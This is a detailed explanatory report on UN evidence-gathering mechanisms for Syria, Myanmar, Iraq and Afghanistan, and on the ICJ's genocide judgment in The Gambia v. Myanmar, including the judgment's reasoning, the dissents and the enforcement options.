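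The IIIM cannot share its files with Syrian prosecutors because of the death penalty, but it can still train officials and advise them on archives. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Syria, international mechanism discuss cooperation on evidence, transitional justice* that Petit discussed evidence management with the National Commission on 19 August, eight days after the court sentenced Assad to death. After the visit, Petit said only that he took note of Syria's efforts and that justice had to be fair and inclusive.

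Even training is uncomfortable, because investigators trained by the UN may use what they learn in cases that end in execution. But refusing all contact would leave them less able to protect witnesses and test confessions, so training seems the better choice as long as the IIIM keeps it separate from the mechanism's case files. The death penalty also makes foreign trials more important, since European states cannot send suspects to Syria without assurances that they will not face execution.

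Syria could give the ICC jurisdiction by joining the court or by making a declaration that covers crimes since 2011. The court's prosecutor visited Damascus at the new authorities' invitation in January 2025, but the government appears to have done neither. It has emphasised Syrian-led trials. A declaration would also expose the government's own commanders to investigation, because a government cannot limit the court to its enemies' crimes. The ICC cannot impose the death penalty, but it would still need Russia to surrender Assad.

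### Was the mechanism a substitute for action?

Critics can fairly say that the IIIM allowed governments to respond to atrocities without stopping them. The war went on for eight years after the Assembly created the IIIM, which could store evidence in Geneva but could not protect hospitals from air strikes. The threat of prosecution did not persuade Assad to leave, and armed rebels eventually removed him. Governments have also not fully funded the work they ask for, so the IIIM has had to turn down requests for witness interviews and analysis.

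The mechanism did not replace a stronger measure that states were about to take. The General Assembly created it 31 months after the vetoed referral, and Russia could have vetoed any binding measure in the Security Council. Without the mechanism, the commission would probably have kept issuing reports, and national prosecutors would have run scattered investigations.

The mechanism's defenders argue that evidence preserved for years became usable once Assad fell. The French warrants support this argument. In the Nabout case, judges could issue a warrant for Assad six weeks after his fall because investigators, with the mechanism's help, had built much of the case while he was still in office. Many of the cases that led to convictions in Germany and Sweden began before he fell and did not depend on a new government in Damascus, which suggests that preserved evidence can be useful even without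 a change of government.

Inside Syria, most of the potential benefit of the IIIM's work has yet to be realized. The new government has access to the old one's archives, so it can find originals of some papers that activists smuggled abroad. The IIIM's copies matter most where the originals have disappeared, and its earlier interviews may be the best record of what witnesses remembered before years of exile and publicity. Syrian courts are already sentencing people for these crimes, but the IIIM's material is kept out of the gravest cases because they carry the death penalty.

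## The Myanmar mechanism and similar bodies for Iraq and Afghanistan

On 27 September 2018 the Human Rights Council voted by 35 to 3, with 7 abstentions, to create the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM). Like the IIIM for Syria, it collects evidence of grave crimes and prepares files for prosecutors. Myanmar has never let IIMM staff into the country, and none of the criminal investigations the IIMM is known to support has yet led to a trial. The UN's team for Iraq, by contrast, could work at the crime scenes because the Iraqi government had invited it, but it closed when the government no longer wanted it there.

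### Why nobody proposed a referral

The Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Myanmar in March 2017, later chaired by the former Indonesian attorney general Marzuki Darusman. That August, after militants attacked police posts, the army began what it called clearance operations against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Rakhine State. The mission estimated that about 10,000 people died and more than 725,000 fled to Bangladesh, according to RMF24's *Historyczny wyrok. Kraj uznany za odpowiedzialny za ludobójstwo*. Myanmar refused to let the mission in, so its investigators interviewed 875 victims and witnesses outside the country.

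In August 2018 the mission called for the prosecution of senior generals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It published six names, including that of the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, whereas the Darfur commission had kept its list sealed. It asked the Security Council to refer Myanmar to the ICC or to create a special tribunal. It wanted a UN body to collect and preserve the evidence until one of these happened.

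The Security Council has never voted on either proposal. By April 2026 no member had put forward a draft referral, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *From impunity to justice* (2026), a paper by Tom Andrews, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on Myanmar. China and Russia had vetoed a much milder draft on Myanmar in 2007. In October 2018 they also tried to stop Darusman from briefing the Council, but the veto does not apply to procedural questions, and the meeting went ahead with the minimum nine votes. The Council's only resolution on the crisis, in December 2022, stressed the importance of accountability but did not use Chapter VII.

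This looks like the "pocket veto" that kept the Syria referral off the agenda until 2014, and it has spared Russia and China from defending their position in public.

The Human Rights Council could act on the mission's third request without the Security Council. The European Union and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 mostly Muslim-majority states, jointly sponsored resolution 39/2, which created the mechanism. China, the Philippines and Burundi voted against the resolution. The General Assembly later welcomed the mechanism. Myanmar's government has never recognised it and calls it a political device for pressuring a sovereign state.

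### The mission's evidence and the witnesses' consent

Resolution 39/2 entitled the IIMM to use the information the mission had collected (IIMM 2020). The mission spent part of its last year preparing this material and handed it over in 2019, according to BNI's *UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar hands over evidence to new body*. The IIMM therefore started with two years of interviews and did not have to find every witness itself.

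The IIMM shares the material it holds with an authority only if the person or organisation that provided it has agreed to that particular recipient, according to its *Report of the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar* (2025). Suppose a refugee told the mission in 2018 how soldiers killed her brother. The IIMM would need her consent to send her account to a prosecutor in Buenos Aires, and separate consent to send it to The Hague. By the time the IIMM asked, she might have moved to another camp, changed her telephone number or decided that the risk was too great.

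The IIMM asked even more of witnesses when it sought their consent to share statements in The Gambia's case at the ICJ. Both sides receive the evidence, so witnesses had to accept that the Myanmar authorities would see their statements. IIMM staff also removed identifying details that might put someone in danger.

These rules cause delays and mean that some evidence is lost, but having no such rules would be worse. Many witnesses live in neighbouring countries without legal status and could be deported to Myanmar, where the military has threatened and killed people who work against it. The IIMM cannot give them physical protection or a visa. If it shared one witness's account without permission, others would have good reason to stop talking to it.

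### How it differs from the Syria mechanism

The two mechanisms have almost the same core task, but the IIIM answers to the General Assembly and the IIMM to the Human Rights Council. The IIMM's funding still depends on the Assembly, which approves the UN budget.

Both mandates cover crimes committed since 2011 and are open-ended. States created the IIMM largely in response to the attacks on the Rohingya, before the military coup of February 2021 set off a civil war across the country. Because resolution 39/2 covered all of Myanmar and set no end date, the IIMM could investigate the new crimes without another vote. It has one team for crimes against the Rohingya and another for all other crimes, including those since the coup.

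The IIIM gained entry to Syria after Assad fell, but the IIMM has had no similar chance to enter Myanmar. The IIMM reports that it has sent the Myanmar authorities more than two dozen requests for information or access and received no answer. Some of the authorities' opponents have helped. The National Unity Government, formed by politicians ousted in the coup, gave the IIMM details of its investigation into one alleged crime.

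Bangladesh lets investigators interview refugees in the camps around Cox's Bazar. Other governments in the region have cooperated less, although many witnesses live in their countries. The IIMM has cooperation arrangements with only 12 states. Its convention with France came into force in July 2026 and lets each side request evidence from the other. Austria and Belgium changed their laws in 2024 to make cooperation possible.

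The IIMM can also share its evidence for a wider range of purposes. The resolutions behind both mechanisms refer to criminal proceedings, but the IIMM's terms of reference allow it to share information for other purposes, case by case, if this serves justice or could deter further crimes. The IIMM gives investigations into sanctions violations as an example.

Its head, the American prosecutor Nicholas Koumjian, explained why this is useful in an August 2026 press briefing that the United Nations transcribed. To convict someone of aiding war crimes by selling aircraft parts to Myanmar's military, a prosecutor must show that the seller knew the parts would contribute to the crimes and kept selling them, which Koumjian called very difficult to prove. It may be easier to show that the seller broke a national law on what companies can supply to Myanmar. A sanctions conviction would establish little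 about the people the air force killed, but it could make further deliveries harder to arrange.

### What it had collected by 2026

By September 2026 the IIMM had evidence from more than 1,600 sources, including over 750 witness testimonies, up from about 1,300 sources and nearly 600 testimonies a year earlier. Koumjian (2026), in *Statement at the 63rd Regular Session of the Human Rights Council*, told governments that his staff had identified some of the military units behind air strikes on civilians and the airbases they flew from. They had also identified commanders and interrogators at military detention facilities where prisoners described torture and gang rape.

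Air strikes illustrate what investigators can and cannot do from abroad. Only Myanmar's military has aeroplanes, so if one bombs a school, there is little doubt which side was responsible. Satellite images and videos can show that no military target stood nearby, and analysts can work out which base and unit were involved. But investigators usually need someone from inside the chain of command to find out who chose the school and what that person knew about it. The IIMM therefore looks for defectors, who have described the army's structure, deployments and orders.

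Drone strikes are harder to attribute because armed opposition groups also use drones, and the IIMM is examining one strike that such a group may have carried out. Most of the IIMM's evidence concerns the security forces and their militias, according to its *Myanmar Mechanism investigations reveal deliberate attacks on civilians by the Myanmar military* (2026). But the IIMM is also investigating the Arakan Army, an ethnic Rakhine force that now controls most of Rakhine State, over alleged beheadings, torture and summary executions.

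Some of the Myanmar mechanism's work reconstructs what happened after the killings. In September 2025 it published a summary of its research on seven groups of Rohingya villages that the authorities destroyed in 2017. Its analysts used witness accounts, satellite images and official records to show that the authorities had seized the land and built border police bases on it. They also named companies that took part.

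The IIMM has shared 146 packages of evidence and analysis since it began. According to its annual reports, it shared 27 of these, with 6,626 items, in the year to June 2026, and more than 37 packages and 24,000 items on the Rohingya alone in the year before. The drop may partly reflect the end of the written phase of the ICJ case in late 2024. Package counts are also hard to compare because a package can contain one expert analysis or thousands of files.

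### The ICC case and the border with Bangladesh

Without a referral, the ICC had no jurisdiction over crimes that took place entirely in Myanmar, which has not joined the court. In April 2018, Fatou Bensouda, then the court's prosecutor, argued that it did have jurisdiction over the alleged deportation of the Rohingya, because deportation is complete only when the victims cross a border, and the Rohingya had crossed into Bangladesh, which is a member. The judges agreed on 6 September 2018, three weeks before the vote on resolution 39/2, and held that the court has jurisdiction if at least one element of a crime takes place on a member's territory.

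Suppose soldiers shoot twenty people in a Rohingya village and burn the houses, and the survivors flee across the river to Bangladesh. The International Criminal Court can try a general for deporting the survivors, and for persecution if he targeted them because they were Rohingya. The prosecutor cannot charge the twenty murders, because they took place entirely in Myanmar, but can use them as evidence that the survivors were forced to leave. A Security Council referral would have covered the murders too, and could have allowed a charge of genocide.

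In November 2019 the judges authorised a full investigation. It can cover crimes committed at least partly in Bangladesh since June 2010, or in any other member state since that state joined, if they are sufficiently linked to the violence of 2016 and 2017. Andrews argues that recent crimes by the Arakan Army and Rohingya armed groups probably meet this test. More than 154,000 Rohingya have crossed into Bangladesh since early 2024, so the question affects many victims. By April 2026, however, the prosecutor's office had given no sign of widening its investigation.

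The next prosecutor, Karim Khan, announced on 27 November 2024 that he had requested a warrant for Min Aung Hlaing for deportation and persecution. According to the IIMM's *Myanmar Mechanism advances its identification of perpetrators* (2025), the mechanism's evidence contributed to the investigation behind this request. Semafor's *ICC prosecutor seeks arrest warrant for Myanmar junta chief* (2024) reported that observers expected the judges to take up to three months. The court had still not made the outcome public in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *What is the International Criminal Court?*

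The judges may have ruled long ago without announcing it. After Khan's announcement they changed the court's regulations so that requests for warrants are secret unless the judges order otherwise, and their decisions can be secret too. Secrecy can help the police catch a suspect who does not know about a warrant, but it helps little here because Khan had already said publicly whom he wanted to arrest. The judges can publish a warrant to deter further crimes, and the military's attacks on civilians give them a reason to do so. In December 2025 the court's administration reported that the lack of information was eroding survivors' trust.

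The ICC has no similar basis for jurisdiction over most crimes since the coup. If an aircraft bombs a monastery in central Myanmar and the survivors stay in the country, nothing connects the attack to a member state. The National Unity Government tried to solve this in July 2021 by accepting the court's jurisdiction over all crimes in Myanmar since 2002. The prosecutor's office confirmed receiving the declaration but has not said whether it is valid.

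It is unclear whether the National Unity Government can speak for Myanmar. In 2014 the prosecutor's office rejected a declaration submitted on behalf of Mohamed Morsi, the Egyptian president removed by the army. But the UN has not settled who represents Myanmar, and the last civilian government's ambassador still holds Myanmar's seat in New York. Andrews wants an ICC member to refer the situation, which would make the prosecutor take a position that judges could review. Any of the court's 125 members could do this without the Security Council, so it is hard to blame only China and Russia for the lack of a ruling.

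### The Argentine warrants

A case in Argentina has publicly progressed further than the ICC's. The Burmese Rohingya Organisation UK, a campaign group, filed a complaint there in November 2019 because Argentine law allows universal jurisdiction over genocide and crimes against humanity. A lower court dismissed it, but an appeals court ordered an investigation in November 2021. Seven Rohingya survivors travelled to Buenos Aires in June 2023 to testify, and the IIMM supplied further evidence.

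In February 2025 an Argentine judge ordered the arrest of 25 people, including Min Aung Hlaing, the former president Htin Kyaw and Aung San Suu Kyi. Suu Kyi led the civilian government in 2017, and the army imprisoned her after the coup. The warrants require the 25 to testify before the judge in the investigation, so a trial is still some way off. Because Argentina relied on universal jurisdiction, the judge could consider killings inside Myanmar that the ICC cannot charge.

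By April 2026 no government was known to have acted on the warrants. The Argentine court had reportedly asked Interpol for a red notice, a request to police forces worldwide to find and detain a suspect, but Interpol had not issued one. Min Aung Hlaing had visited Belarus, China, Kazakhstan, Russia and Thailand. None of these countries belongs to the ICC, so even a public ICC warrant would not have obliged them to arrest him.

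His new office may also protect him. He became president in 2026 after an election that critics called neither free nor fair, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026). If courts elsewhere follow the French ruling on Assad, national authorities cannot arrest him while he is head of state, whatever the charge. The ICC does not recognise that immunity, so its undisclosed decision matters more. The ICJ's judges named him repeatedly in their genocide judgment of November 2026 but did not rule on his guilt, according to AFP's *'Fuelling hatred'* (2026).

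Other national authorities have been more cautious than Argentina's. Germany, Indonesia and the Philippines turned down earlier requests because the crimes had too little connection with their countries. Complaints are now pending in Indonesia and the Philippines again, as well as in Australia, Timor-Leste and Türkiye. In February 2026, Timor-Leste assigned a senior prosecutor to examine a complaint, and Myanmar responded by expelling Timor-Leste's senior diplomat. British police have opened a broader investigation, using evidence from the IIMM, into crimes against the Rohingya and crimes since the coup.

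### Iraq: access by consent

Islamic State seized much of northern Iraq in 2014 and killed or enslaved thousands of Yazidis, a religious minority. In August 2017 the Iraqi government asked for international help in preserving the evidence. The next month the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2379, which created the UN Investigative Team to Promote Accountability for Crimes Committed by Da'esh/ISIL (UNITAD). Iraq wanted the team, and Russia and China had no ally to protect from it.

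Because Iraq consented, UNITAD's staff could work there with local officials. The IIMM has no such access to Myanmar. In March 2019, UNITAD helped begin exhuming mass graves in the Yazidi village of Kocho, where forensic specialists could recover remains and bullets. Investigators of the Rohingya killings have to rely on satellite images and survivors' descriptions for much of the same information.

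In return, Iraq gained considerable control over the team's work. UNITAD could investigate only Islamic State, not the Iraqi forces and militias that also committed abuses while fighting it. The resolution made Iraqi authorities the main recipients of the evidence and required Iraq's agreement, case by case, for other uses. But Iraq had no law on genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, and its courts could sentence Islamic State members to death for terrorism. The UN would not supply evidence for trials that could end in execution, so UNITAD could not give much of its material to Iraq. Iraqi officials complained that the team was withholding evidence while helping foreign prosecutors.

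In September 2023, at Iraq's request, the Council extended UNITAD's mandate for only one more year. The team closed in September 2024 with its investigations unfinished, and Iraq had still not passed the law it needed to try Islamic State members for genocide. Russia had ended the Syria chemical weapons inquiry with a veto in 2017. Iraq has no veto, but UNITAD needed Iraq's consent as well as a renewed mandate, so Iraq could end the team's work by withdrawing its support. Syria's new government could stop the IIIM's visits, but it could not close the IIIM, which would keep its evidence and continue working with foreign prosecutors.

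### Afghanistan: a new mechanism with a court available

The Human Rights Council created an independent investigative mechanism for Afghanistan on 6 October 2025, without a vote. The European Union led the drafting, and human rights groups had been asking for one since the Taliban returned to power in August 2021. Its mandate resembles those of the Syria and Myanmar mechanisms and covers past and present crimes by all sides. The Council did not need the Taliban's consent to create the mechanism, but without it investigators may have to build cases largely from exiles' testimony and digital evidence, as the Myanmar mechanism does.

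Afghanistan joined the ICC in 2003, which gives this mechanism an advantage over the one for Myanmar. The court can try crimes committed anywhere in the country since then, without a referral or an argument that the crime crossed a border. In July 2025 it issued public warrants for two senior Taliban leaders for persecuting women and girls. The ICC is therefore an obvious court to receive new evidence on the Taliban, although it still has nobody to make the arrests.

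The broad mandate may matter most for suspects who are a low priority for the International Criminal Court. In 2021 its prosecutor, Karim Khan, decided to concentrate on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State, and to give lower priority to alleged crimes by American forces and the former Afghan government. The mechanism can preserve evidence of those alleged crimes in case a later prosecutor or a national court pursues them.

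### What the UN's shortage of money has cost

The Council created the Afghanistan mechanism while the UN was shrinking the Myanmar mechanism (IIMM). Many states pay their UN contributions late or not in full, so an approved budget no longer guarantees the money. In 2025 the IIMM received 11 million dollars, or 73 per cent of its approved regular budget, which implies a shortfall of about 4 million. A separate UN savings programme then required it to cut a fifth of its regular-budget posts in 2026.

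Donors withdrew as well. The only funder of the IIMM's projects on witness protection and on analysing evidence in Burmese ended its support and left a joint project on open-source investigations, which use material such as social media posts and satellite images. The IIMM has lost an investigator post funded by the UN regular budget, as well as donor-funded specialists in sexual violence and crimes against children. It has told its remaining staff to give these cases priority, but a general investigator may not have the training to interview a child or a rape survivor without doing further harm.

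The number of testimonies still rose by more than 150 in a year, so the cuts have not stopped the IIMM's basic work. They have done more damage to translation and witness protection, which these totals do not measure. Most of the evidence is in Burmese or other languages of Myanmar, and investigators cannot use a seized order until someone has read it. Witnesses need protection for years after an interview, and their number grows with every field mission.

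Moving the Syria mechanism to the regular budget made it less dependent on donors, but the IIMM's shortfall shows that the regular budget does not guarantee full funding. States that want less investigation, or want to save money, can weaken such a body without a vote by paying their UN dues late.

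## The Gambia v. Myanmar: from UN findings to a binding judgment

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, the first time it had held any state responsible for committing genocide. The UN fact-finding mission had called for genocide prosecutions more than eight years earlier, but the Security Council had never voted on the mission's proposals. The Gambia, a small West African country, used the mission's findings to bring the case to the ICJ, where no state has a veto.

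### How The Gambia could sue

The ICJ's jurisdiction came from Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which both countries had joined. Article IX lets a party take disputes about the convention to the ICJ, including disputes over another party's responsibility for genocide. Myanmar ratified the convention in 1956 without a reservation to Article IX. China and the United States made reservations, so no state can sue them under it without their consent. Bangladesh, which had taken in most of the refugees, had also qualified its acceptance of Article IX, so it would have had difficulty suing.

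The Gambia's justice minister at the time, Abubacarr Tambadou, had worked as a prosecutor at the UN tribunal for Rwanda and had visited the refugee camps in Bangladesh. His government filed the case on 11 November 2019 with the backing of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. A state can sue only if a dispute already exists, and the mission's reports helped The Gambia meet this condition. In October 2019 it had sent Myanmar a formal note that relied on the mission's findings. Myanmar did not answer, and the judges later took its silence as a sign that it rejected the claim.

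Myanmar objected that the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation was the real applicant. Only states can be parties before the ICJ, so upholding the objection would have ended the case. The International Court of Justice (2022) ruled that The Gambia was suing in its own name and that the organisation's support did not change this.

Myanmar's other main objection was that The Gambia had suffered no injury. The judges answered that every party to the Genocide Convention has a common interest in seeing the others comply with it. The court had reasoned similarly in 2012 in Belgium's case against Senegal under the Convention against Torture. If only injured states could sue, there might be no state able to bring a case against a government that attacks its own minority. The court upheld its jurisdiction by fifteen votes to one, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The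 Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. Eleven other states, including Britain, France, Germany and the Maldives, then intervened to argue about how to interpret the convention.

South Africa has used the same route against Israel over Gaza. The Mail & Guardian reports that the written arguments in that case will continue until May 2029. A state can start such a case without the Security Council, but it has to wait years for a result.

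### An interim order after 73 days

The ICJ confirmed in 2001 that provisional measures, its interim orders in a pending case, are binding. To obtain them, the applicant must show that the court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm, but it does not have to prove genocide.

Aung San Suu Kyi, who then led Myanmar's civilian government, went to The Hague in December 2019 to oppose The Gambia's request. She told the judges that The Gambia had given an incomplete and misleading account of a fight against insurgents. On 23 January 2020 all 17 judges, including the one Myanmar had appointed for the case, ordered Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya, to ensure that its military and any irregular armed units committed none, and to preserve evidence. According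 to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide*, Myanmar had to report on its compliance within four months and every six months after that.

At this stage, The Gambia's claim only had to be plausible, so the mission's low standard of proof was not a problem. The judges cited the mission's reports, including its warning that the Rohingya still in Myanmar were in danger.

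It is hard to tell how much the order prevented. In April 2020 Myanmar's president issued directives against committing genocide and destroying evidence. The army has not carried out another campaign against the Rohingya on the scale of 2017, but this may have other causes. Most of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine had already fled, and the army was fighting the Arakan Army there. After the 2021 coup it was also fighting opponents across the country.

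The order did not make the remaining Rohingya safe. In 2024 the military conscripted Rohingya men to fight the Arakan Army, and many more families fled to Bangladesh, some to escape the Arakan Army, which the order did not bind. For years outsiders could not check what Myanmar was telling the judges, because its compliance reports became public only late in the case.

In the final judgment, the International Court of Justice examined Myanmar's compliance with the two measures on genocidal acts and the one on evidence. Nearly seven years after ordering these measures, it found that Myanmar had breached its duty to preserve evidence. Neither the IIMM's summary of the judgment nor the law firm Aceris Law's lists a breach of the other two. At the January 2026 hearings, The Gambia's lawyer Yasmin Al Ameen had accused Myanmar of destroying evidence to hide how many people had died, according to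 The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026).

### Turning UN reports into proof

For the final judgment, The Gambia had to prove genocide by "fully conclusive" evidence. It relied heavily on the mission's reports, and Myanmar set out to discredit them. Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, argued that neither the reports nor the statements the mission had collected met the court's standard (CNI News, *Myanmar argues Gambia's statements do not meet evidentiary standards*, 2026). Myanmar's lawyers said that a document deserves no extra weight because the UN produced it. According to Adnan, they wanted the judges to consider each report's sources, method and quality, and the access its authors had.

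The questions about the mission's findings were reasonable, because the mission had applied a lower standard of proof than the court's and its investigators had never seen the villages. Most of the people they interviewed were anonymous, so Myanmar's lawyers could not question them. The Gambia replied that the ICJ had used UN reporting in the Srebrenica case and that Myanmar's refusal to cooperate was no reason to dismiss such reporting here. Otherwise, a government could weaken the case against it by keeping investigators out.

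In June 2020 the Human Rights Council called on the IIMM to cooperate with the ICJ, and the IIMM gave both sides a selection of its evidence. IIMM's *ICJ* lists 40 detailed witness statements, nine analytical reports, notes of two meetings with military defectors, and an affidavit by its head, Nicholas Koumjian. The reports covered subjects such as anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook, the seizure of Rohingya land, and the army command responsible for Rakhine. One examined evidence of weapons held by the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), the militant group whose attacks preceded the 2017 operations. This was relevant to Myanmar's defence that it had been fighting ARSA.

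The judges also heard some witnesses in person at hearings from 12 to 29 January 2026. The Gambia called three witnesses and an expert, and Myanmar called one witness. IIMM's *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026) records that much of the evidence concerned three villages, Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu.

The court assessed the mission and the IIMM separately. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic writes that the judges were somewhat cautious about the mission's findings because it used a lower standard of proof. He adds that they considered its methods rigorous and its reports on the whole more credible than similar sources they had relied on in earlier cases. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) says the mission's corroboration of its information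 was central to this assessment.

The judges gave the IIMM's reports "considerable weight", in Milanovic's summary, after noting that the IIMM collected evidence with proof beyond reasonable doubt in mind. According to the IIMM, the court gave this weight to the witness statements and to six of the reports. The IIMM does not explain how the court treated the other three.

In 2019 the mission went beyond its first report and found, on reasonable grounds, a strong inference that the state had genocidal intent. The judges did not count this finding as evidence because they gave no weight to other bodies' legal conclusions. They used the mission's account of what soldiers had done and decided for themselves what the soldiers had intended.

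Myanmar's refusal to cooperate helped The Gambia. Where Myanmar controlled the relevant information, the judges allowed themselves "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". The ICJ had taken the same approach in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters. For example, if satellite images show a village burning while an army unit is stationed there, and the army will not release the unit's orders, the judges can more readily conclude that the unit set the fires. The Gambia still bore the burden of proof.

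### How the majority found intent

The court examined the three villages in detail and seven others more briefly. Survivors of Min Gyi (Tula Toli) had told the mission that soldiers trapped the villagers on a riverbank and shot the men and boys. The soldiers then took women and girls to houses, raped them and set the houses on fire.

The judges accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths across northern Rakhine without fixing a final number. They found that 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed, and cited estimates that up to 2,109 children under five had died, according to WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026).

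The court found that Myanmar had committed three of the five kinds of act listed in the convention's definition of genocide: killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures intended to prevent births. It did not find that Myanmar had committed a fourth, inflicting living conditions meant to destroy the group physically. About 815,000 Rohingya had lived in northern Rakhine before the operations, and the court held that this number alone made them a substantial part of the group, large enough that an attack on them could count as genocide.

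The judges then had to decide whether the forces that committed these acts intended to destroy that part of the group. The Akin note explains that they considered many factors together rather than looking for one uniform pattern of conduct. These included decades of discrimination, the military's hate speech, earlier operations against the Rohingya, and the way soldiers picked out Rohingya villages. They also considered the rapes, the attacks on children, the scale of the violence, and the settlement of other communities on Rohingya land.

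The convention does not list some of these factors, such as denying people citizenship or expelling them, as genocidal acts. But the majority held that such conduct could help to show why soldiers killed and raped.

Myanmar offered counterinsurgency, forcible displacement and collective punishment as other explanations. The court accepted that ARSA had attacked at least 30 security posts on 25 August 2017 and that credible evidence linked it to violence against civilians. But the court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, said that the executions, the rapes, the targeting of babies and the attacks on fleeing civilians "are not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations". Milanovic notes that soldiers already had most of the victims in their power. Myanmar could therefore hardly describe these deaths as an unintended result of fighting with ARSA.

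The majority also held that the scale and methods of the violence went beyond what a wish to punish the Rohingya could explain.

Forcible displacement was a more plausible explanation, because the army did drive out most of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine. The court rejected it too. As Klamberg points out, all the judges agreed that an intent to displace people can exist alongside an intent to destroy them. They disagreed about whether the evidence proved both. An army that only wants people to leave does not need to execute men it has already captured or shoot at families running for the border, which supports the majority's view.

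The majority's view of what it means to destroy a group also helped The Gambia. The court held that a group can be destroyed without killing its members. The convention lists the forcible transfer of children as an act of genocide, although the children survive. On this view, mass rape and the killing of children can threaten a group's future even if most of its members escape.

### Why six judges dissented

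The six dissenters thought the majority had not ruled out other reasonable explanations. Akin reports that they also accused the majority of weakening the standard of proof by adding together pieces of context.

This is a serious objection. Hate speech, discriminatory laws, burnt villages and new settlements on Rohingya land all fit a plan to expel the Rohingya for good. If each of these facts is as consistent with expulsion as with destruction, adding them together does not make destruction more likely. Massacres in some villages could also have been meant to terrify people in others into leaving. More than 700,000 people reached Bangladesh alive, and the 10,000 deaths were just over one per cent of the 815,000 Rohingya who had lived in northern Rakhine.

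Earlier cases also support the dissenters. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the court found that genocide took place at Srebrenica but did not infer genocide from the wider campaign of killings and expulsions. In 2015 it rejected Croatia's claim against Serbia because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable explanation for the crimes there. The Darfur commission reasoned similarly when it decided that attackers who spared many young men wanted to crush a rebellion and empty the villages. Six of the fifteen judges heard the same evidence and disagreed with the inference, which also makes it awkward to call it the only reasonable one.

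Cohen and Shany (2026) argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the court's approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They doubt that the approach will necessarily strengthen the convention. If courts call most violent expulsions genocide, the word may no longer refer specifically to attempts to destroy a people.

The majority can fairly reply that judges normally weigh circumstantial evidence as a whole, and that facts which each have an innocent explanation may have none in combination. But this only works if some of the evidence points towards destruction rather than expulsion, and the killing of captives and small children does so more clearly than the citizenship laws. The outcome also depends on what counts as destruction. Anyone who thinks destroying a group means killing most of it will probably side with the dissenters, while the majority's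 broader definition makes its conclusion much easier to defend.

Legally, the split makes no difference. A judgment by nine votes to six is as binding as a unanimous one, and Myanmar cannot appeal.

### Reasonable grounds and the duty to investigate

The judges required less evidence to show that Myanmar should have investigated. Under the convention, a state must investigate as soon as there are reasonable grounds to suspect genocide or a related offence, such as incitement or complicity. The investigation must be prompt, thorough, effective, independent and impartial.

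A commission's standard of proof is close to this threshold, so its report can provide the grounds for suspicion. A government that reads credible evidence of genocide by its soldiers has to investigate at that point and cannot wait for a court to find the evidence fully conclusive.

Myanmar had set up its own commission of enquiry. Three days before the 2020 order, the commission announced that soldiers had probably committed war crimes but that there was no evidence of genocidal intent. The army had sentenced seven soldiers to ten years in prison for killing ten Rohingya men in the village of Inn Din. It released them after less than a year, while two Reuters journalists who had uncovered the killings spent more than 16 months in prison. The ICJ ruled that Myanmar's commissions, military proceedings and few prosecutions did not fulfil its duty.

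The court also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by civilians who acted alongside its security forces, and had not passed the laws the convention requires. It rejected one of The Gambia's claims, that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide. The court had found that the military ran a coordinated Facebook network against the Rohingya, but it used this as evidence of intent.

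### What the court ordered

The court ordered Myanmar to pass laws that give full effect to the Genocide Convention, to start investigating suspects immediately, and to prosecute and punish them if the evidence warrants it. The suspects could include the president, Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the armed forces in 2017. Myanmar must also guarantee that it will not repeat the violations.

The remaining orders require Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return home safely, voluntarily and with dignity, to reunite families, and to compensate people for damage that these steps cannot repair. Within two years, Myanmar must report what it has done and propose an amount of compensation. The court will decide on the compensation in a later phase. It accepted that The Gambia could claim these remedies for the Rohingya although The Gambia had suffered no injury itself.

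Myanmar's parliament could pass a genocide law quickly, but returning the refugees is much harder. About 1.2 million Rohingya refugees live in Bangladesh, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Arakan Army, which controls most of Rakhine State, was not a party to the case, and witnesses accuse it of attacking Rohingya too. Even a government in Naypyidaw that wanted to comply could not guarantee safety in areas it does not control. The authorities have also demolished many refugees' villages and built police bases on the land.

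### Myanmar's response and the Security Council

Myanmar rejected the ruling the next day. Khine Khine Soe, a spokeswoman for the president, called it "unfair" because six judges had disagreed. On 25 November Min Aung Hlaing refused to accept requirements he considers "inappropriate". That position could still allow him to pass a genocide law while refusing to investigate himself and his generals.

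The Gambia's justice minister, Dawda Jallow, said after the verdict that he was counting first on voluntary compliance, and that the UN Charter offered ways to enforce the decision (Africanews, *Gambia pays tribute to Rohingya after ICJ genocide ruling against Myanmar*, 2026).

The main way to enforce a judgment is Article 94(2) of the UN Charter, which would let The Gambia turn to the Security Council without being a member of it. The Council "may, if it deems necessary", make recommendations or decide on measures, so it does not have to act even if no permanent member uses its veto.

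The Council has never imposed measures under this article. In 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had unlawfully supported armed rebels in Nicaragua and mined the country's harbours. Nicaragua took the judgment to the Council, where the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance.

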